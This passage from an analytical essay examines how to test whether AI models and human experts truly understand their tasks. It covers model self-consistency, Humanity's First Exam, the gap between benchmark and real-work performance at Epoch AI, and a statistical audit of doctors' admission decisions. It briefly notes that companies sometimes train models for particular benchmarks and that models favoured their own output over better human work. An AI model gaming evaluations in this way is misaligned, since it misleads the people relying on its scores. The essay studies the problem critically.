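In another test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged what it had written. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for its GPT-4o. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a haiku should have agreed with itself, so some of the failures look more like inconsistency than a wrong rule.

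The researchers consider two objections. The first is that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. When they also required correct answers to several classification questions, the models did only modestly better on the remaining ones. The second is that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. The researchers respond only with selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make, which can't show how often people make mistakes. They could have measured this by giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Without that comparison, the rates don't separate misunderstanding from ordinary error.

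Feynman's students could define Brewster's angle perfectly but couldn't use it, so a definition isn't a keystone for people who have learned it by heart. The gap between defining and using may be less peculiar to machines than the paper suggests. This weakens the paper's claim about a non-human kind of misunderstanding, but it strengthens the case against exams that ask only for definitions, since people can also pass them without understanding.

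### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in models' abilities using tasks that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and solved every group at least once in four attempts. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

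In Chomsky's terms, these models seem to have the competence for nearly all the tasks but fall short in performance. This shortfall matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But a stricter rule lowers anyone's score. A candidate who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, will answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. To tell whether 85.8% is low, we would need to know how people do under the same rule.

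The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Selecting questions this way helps locate weaknesses but exaggerates how common they are, so the scores don't show how often a model fails on everyday questions in general.

The kind of mistake is more informative than the error rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions about images. It aimed to establish, independently of model results, that people could solve the tasks, and it tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from the text or from general knowledge. Because the two tests had different selection rules, together they are better evidence of a visual problem than either is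 alone.

Consistency by itself proves little. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people with models that stand in for them in surveys. A model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, more often than people did, but about 21% of the time it gave contradictory responses to opposite statements about its personality. A model can repeat a stored reply perfectly, so a test of consistency has to vary the question as well as repeat it, as the groups of four in *Humanity's First Exam* do.

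### Benchmark scores and real work

Another approach is to have candidates do the actual work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of benchmark results with about the same score, but on Epoch's own tasks Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%.

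In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why performance on benchmarks differs from performance at work. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, as schools prepare pupils for the SAT. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context itself, use tools and handle the complications that staff face.

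An index can also hide real differences by averaging, because two candidates with the same total can have different strengths without either having used a trick. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the two models' predecessors. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, with a record score in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Both averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks in October 2026.

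The 17-point gap therefore doesn't show that one model understands more than the other, and a different set of work tasks gives the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was poor at software engineering. An employer would learn most from the set of tasks that most resembles the job.

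Hong's description of the mistakes is better evidence about understanding than the averages are. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A person can write a competent report without seeing which result matters, but it's hard to say they have grasped the subject.

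### Whether experts know more than the records

The deeper tests described so far compare answers with a standard. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) instead test whether an expert's judgements contain information that nobody could get from the recorded data. They studied doctors' decisions about whether to admit each of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, can help doctors make this decision.

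The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or otherwise had a bad outcome. They counted sending a patient home as correct if none of this happened and the patient wasn't readmitted within 30 days. By this measure, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a risk score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

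To look for extra information, the researchers proceeded as follows:

- They paired patients who were identical on all nine facts.
- In each pair, they tossed a coin (by computer) to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
- They counted the mistakes in the resulting set of decisions, and repeated the process 1,000 times.
- They checked how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

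If the doctors used only the nine facts, any difference in how they treated two patients who matched on all nine was noise, and swapping the two decisions should not add mistakes on average. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In such a pair, the doctors were either right about both patients or wrong about both.

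| Pairs used | Doctors right about both | Doctors wrong about both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is roughly the chance of doing this well without extra information. Among the first 1,000 pairs, 44 could be used to distinguish the two explanations. If each were a coin toss, the doctors would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of being right in at least 42. In the last row, 265 of the pairs weren't quite identical, so that result is weaker evidence. The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. For example, they may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which isn't one of the nine facts.

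Like the tornado records, these results show that a forecaster can have skill and still be less accurate than a simple rule. A forecaster also can't pass the test by always giving the usual answer. A doctor who admitted everybody, for example, would treat every patient the same, so no swap would change anything.

A doctor could still pass this test without understanding the disease, by asking one useful extra question and following a fixed rule about the answer. A doctor who understood the disease thoroughly but had only the nine facts would fail. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Admitted patients may be more likely to get a procedure because they are already in hospital, and the procedure then counts as proof that admitting them was right. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited in their data, because other specialists decided on the procedures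 and the records include readmissions.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the method to college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. It tests whether the advisers' actions predict later results in ways the administrative records can't explain. The study treats this as necessary for expertly targeted help, but it isn't proof of it.

### When candidates prepare for deeper tests

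Psychologists measure reflective thinking with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. One asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. Many people say first, but the answer is second. Someone who has seen the question before can get it right without reflecting. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) asked 473 people which items they had seen. Between 41% and 75% had seen each item on an established test, compared with 5% to 32% for each item on a new four-item test. The participants averaged 2.88 out of 4 on the old test and 1.44 on the new one. The new questions were also harder, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap.

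In this way, any fixed test of understanding can become a list of facts to memorise. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of their questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is also offering $50,000 in a public contest to find new tasks that models still get wrong. Hiding questions stops candidates from memorising the answers, but they can still train on the same kinds of puzzle because the 20 categories are public.

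A high score after such training is hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 puts a candidate into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI's comparison is unfair to older models, because Astra could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and the older models ran under less favourable conditions. It adds that the test's organisers see the result as a real advance in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence. Both judgements are reasonable, because learning to work out new games is a real ability, even if a model acquired it by practising on many games, but the score doesn't show how well the model handles problems that aren't games.

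How far preparation can replace understanding depends on how widely the examiner varies the questions. Suppose an examiner could make 20 separate changes to a problem, such as moving the pendulum to the Moon or putting it in a falling lift. If the examiner makes at most one change at a time, a candidate needs to memorise only 21 answers, including the one for the original problem. If the examiner can combine the changes freely, there are 2^20, or about a million, versions, and someone who has memorised 10,000 of them will recognise about one question in a hundred. At that point, learning how the pendulum works takes less effort than memorising the answers.

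The examiner must be able to mark all those versions, though. That is easy for a pendulum, where a formula gives the answers, but often impossible in medicine, where nobody knows what would have happened to a patient under different treatment. Audits of real decisions avoid the problem by waiting to see what happens. A doctor who wanted to do well in the audit by Alur and colleagues could learn more about each patient, which would help them. She could also improve her result without learning anything more, by pressing the specialists to operate on the people she had admitted.
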